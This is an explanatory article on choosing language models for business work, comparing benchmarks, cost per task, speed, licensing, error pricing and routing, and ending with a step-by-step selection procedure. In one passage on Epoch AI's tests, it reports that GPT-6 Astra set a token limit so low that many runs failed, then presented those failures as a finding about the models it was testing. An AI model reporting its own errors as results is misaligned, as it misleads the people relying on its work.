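GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, according to Epoch AI. The Remote Labor Index instead gives models complete freelance projects and counts how many they do at least as well as the professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that GPT-5.2 met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

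A small gap in an index can also correspond to a large gap in practical use. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the index and GPT-5.5 scored 55, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. Fable 5 led by five points on the first index but completed two and a half times as many projects on the second.

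But another benchmark built from real projects, Agents' Last Exam, showed no clear difference between those two models. *AI #172* quotes Dawn Song, who announced the benchmark, as placing Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5 in the same performance cluster. They cost about $15.70, $3.80 and $1.33 per task, respectively. Even tasks taken from other people's real work may differ from the reader's own.

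Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment, with about as much background as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for an experiment so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the tested models. Human researchers also make this mistake when they test reasoning models.

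GPT-6 Astra also shared first place on the ECI that month, so the index did identify one of the better models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) add in *The Epoch Brief* that the models did well on clearly defined work and poorly where the task needed judgement. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led the ECI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch AI's standard for employees. These results cover too few tasks to rank close competitors, but they show that even a top-ranked model may not meet a job's requirements.

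### Cost, speed, privacy and licences

A ranking by score alone also leaves out most of what a buyer pays for. The table gives Artificial Analysis's figures for November 2026, taken from its *Meta* page for Meta's models and from O'Shei (2026), *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, for Claude.

| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
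| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 65 | $26.54 | 45 |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | $6.95 | 18 |
| Muse Wonder (high) | 41 | $4.56 | 12.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 |
| Muse Ember (max) | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 |

Muse Ember scores eight points less than Muse Wonder at about a fiftieth of the cost per task, and within a point of Muse Spark 1.3 at about a seventeenth of the cost. Whether Wonder's eight points are worth $6.81 a task depends on how many more of the buyer's own tasks it gets right, which an index can't measure. Some buyers will find that Ember and Wonder both do the job, or that neither does.

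A model can be too slow for a task regardless of its score. O'Shei suggests Fable 5.2 for work that can run overnight, such as searching legal documents, because nobody wants to wait 45 minutes. Users can sometimes pay for more speed. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic offers output from Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the speed for double the price.

Privacy and licensing also rule out some models. All three Muse models in the table are proprietary, so a hospital that can't send records to an outside company can't use Ember, however cheap it is. It needs a model with open weights and a licence that permits its use. Developers can also stop releasing open models. Meta used to release its Llama models openly, but *Life After Llama* describes its switch to a closed model, Muse Spark. Firms that had built on Llama can keep running the old weights, but they have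 to look elsewhere for a successor.

Running a model in-house may also mean accepting a weaker one. Mantell and Stewart put the best open model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and open models struggled even with Epoch AI's clearly defined tasks. A buyer with an easy enough task may not notice the difference.

### What an error costs

To weigh price against accuracy, the buyer has to put a price on errors. If a model charges p per case, makes errors at rate e, and each error costs L to put right, then:

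expected cost per case = p + eL

Suppose model A costs $0.002 per case and gets 22% wrong, while model B costs $0.03 and gets 16% wrong. B is cheaper overall only if:

L > (0.03 − 0.002) / (0.22 − 0.16) ≈ $0.47

Over 100,000 cases, A costs $200 and B costs $3,000. The extra $2,800 prevents 6,000 errors, at about 47 cents each. An employee paid $28 an hour costs about the same per minute, so B pays for itself if a typical error wastes more than a minute of that employee's time. It would for most office work, but it might not for sorting a million old photographs, where nobody corrects the mistakes.

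The break-even point is uncertain because it depends on the gap in error rates. In the firm's test of 200 requests, a gap of 6 points had a 95% interval from −0.7 to 12.7. If the true gap here were 12.7 points, B would save money once an error cost more than 22 cents, but if A were as accurate as B, B would never save money.

Errors also differ in severity. Right-or-wrong scoring ignores this, as *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) complains. Suppose the database rejects 12% of A's queries, and another 10% run but return the wrong rows. For B, the figures are 2% and 14%. A rejected query costs 10 cents of somebody's time, but a wrong figure that reaches a report costs $5. Adding up both kinds of error and the price of the model gives:

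- A: 0.002 + 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 5 ≈ $0.51 per case
- B: 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.14 × 5 ≈ $0.73 per case

B makes fewer errors and costs more overall, even before counting its higher price.

In FoundationalASSIST, for example, Worden and colleagues had language models predict whether a student would answer the next problem correctly. Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct was right 54.0% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 52.3%, so the two look almost equal. But when students got the problem wrong, Qwen had predicted it 51.0% of the time and Llama only 12.6%, because Llama nearly always predicted a correct answer. A tutoring program built on Llama would miss most of the students who needed help.

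Some benchmarks account for the severity of errors in their scores. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page describes a test of legal work in which even a document that meets every requirement gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication. A buyer can also account for severity by marking the worst kinds of error separately and setting a limit on them.

### Sending different requests to different models

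The firm can use more than one model. Routing means sending each request to the model best suited to it, or trying a cheap model first and passing only its failures to another. The item-by-item results show the most that routing could achieve. In the firm's test, the better model solved 140 of the 200 requests, and the other solved 18 of the remaining 60. A perfect router would therefore get 158 right, or 79% instead of 70%.

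Real routers do worse, because something has to decide where each request goes. A database error can be the signal to pass a request from A to B, just as it could be the signal to switch reasoning on. In the example with A and B, this happens on 12% of requests. If B gets half of those right, the combined error rate is 16%, the same as using B for everything, but the cost falls from $0.03 to:

0.002 + 0.12 × 0.03 = $0.0056 per case

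If all errors cost the same, the combination beats A alone once an error costs more than 6 cents. But it doesn't correct A's silent errors, and it can add to them, since B's second attempt may run and return the wrong rows. If silent errors cost the most, the firm would do better to spend the money on checking results.

Routing also makes some users wait for two models, and the firm must keep track of two versions. The firm should test the combination as a single system. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* does this for Claude Fable 5.1, listing it with Opus 5 as a fallback that completes some of the steps. The score is for the pair, so a buyer who uses Fable 5.1 alone may get a different result.

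### A procedure for choosing

1. **Set the limits first.** Write down where the data may go, which licences are acceptable, how long users can wait and the largest acceptable bill. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, make a similar distinction between facts from a model's documentation and its scores on leaderboards. Checking the facts first avoids testing models that the firm could never use.
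2. **Draw up a shortlist from public results.** Three to five models are usually enough, including at least one cheap one. Use benchmarks close to the task, and prefer several to one. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for professions such as law and finance, although Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* warns that they may not apply to every use.
3. **Test the shortlist on the firm's own items.** Record the bill and the time as well as the score. Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that maintains software for building websites, did this with 17 models. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, but Fable 5.1 cost $75 against $120 and took a median of 5.4 minutes against 9.7. Between two models with equal scores, that settles the choice.
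4. **Compare the models in pairs, item by item.** If the interval for a gap includes zero, add items if the decision is worth the expense. Otherwise choose on price, speed or convenience.
5. **Price the errors.** Ask the people who will deal with the mistakes what each kind costs, and work out the break-even point for both ends of the interval.
6. **Try a combination.** Compare the best router with the best single model on requests that played no part in designing it.
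7. **Repeat the test when something changes.** This includes a new version, a new price or a new type of request. Keep the items private so that they remain useful.

When a new version comes out, the firm should run it and the current model on the same items, in the same week. Repeating the test costs little once the items and the scorer exist. At $0.03 a request, running 200 items costs $6. The new model's public score is no substitute, because the scale may have changed. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Muse Spark 1.3 at about 61 on its index, at the "xhigh" setting. Its later *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists the model at 37, at the higher "max" setting, and recommends the newer Muse Wonder. The model is unlikely to have lost 24 points by reasoning more, so the index must have become harder. A buyer who compared Muse Spark's 61 in September with Muse Wonder's 44 in November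 would conclude that Meta's new model was far worse than the one it replaced.
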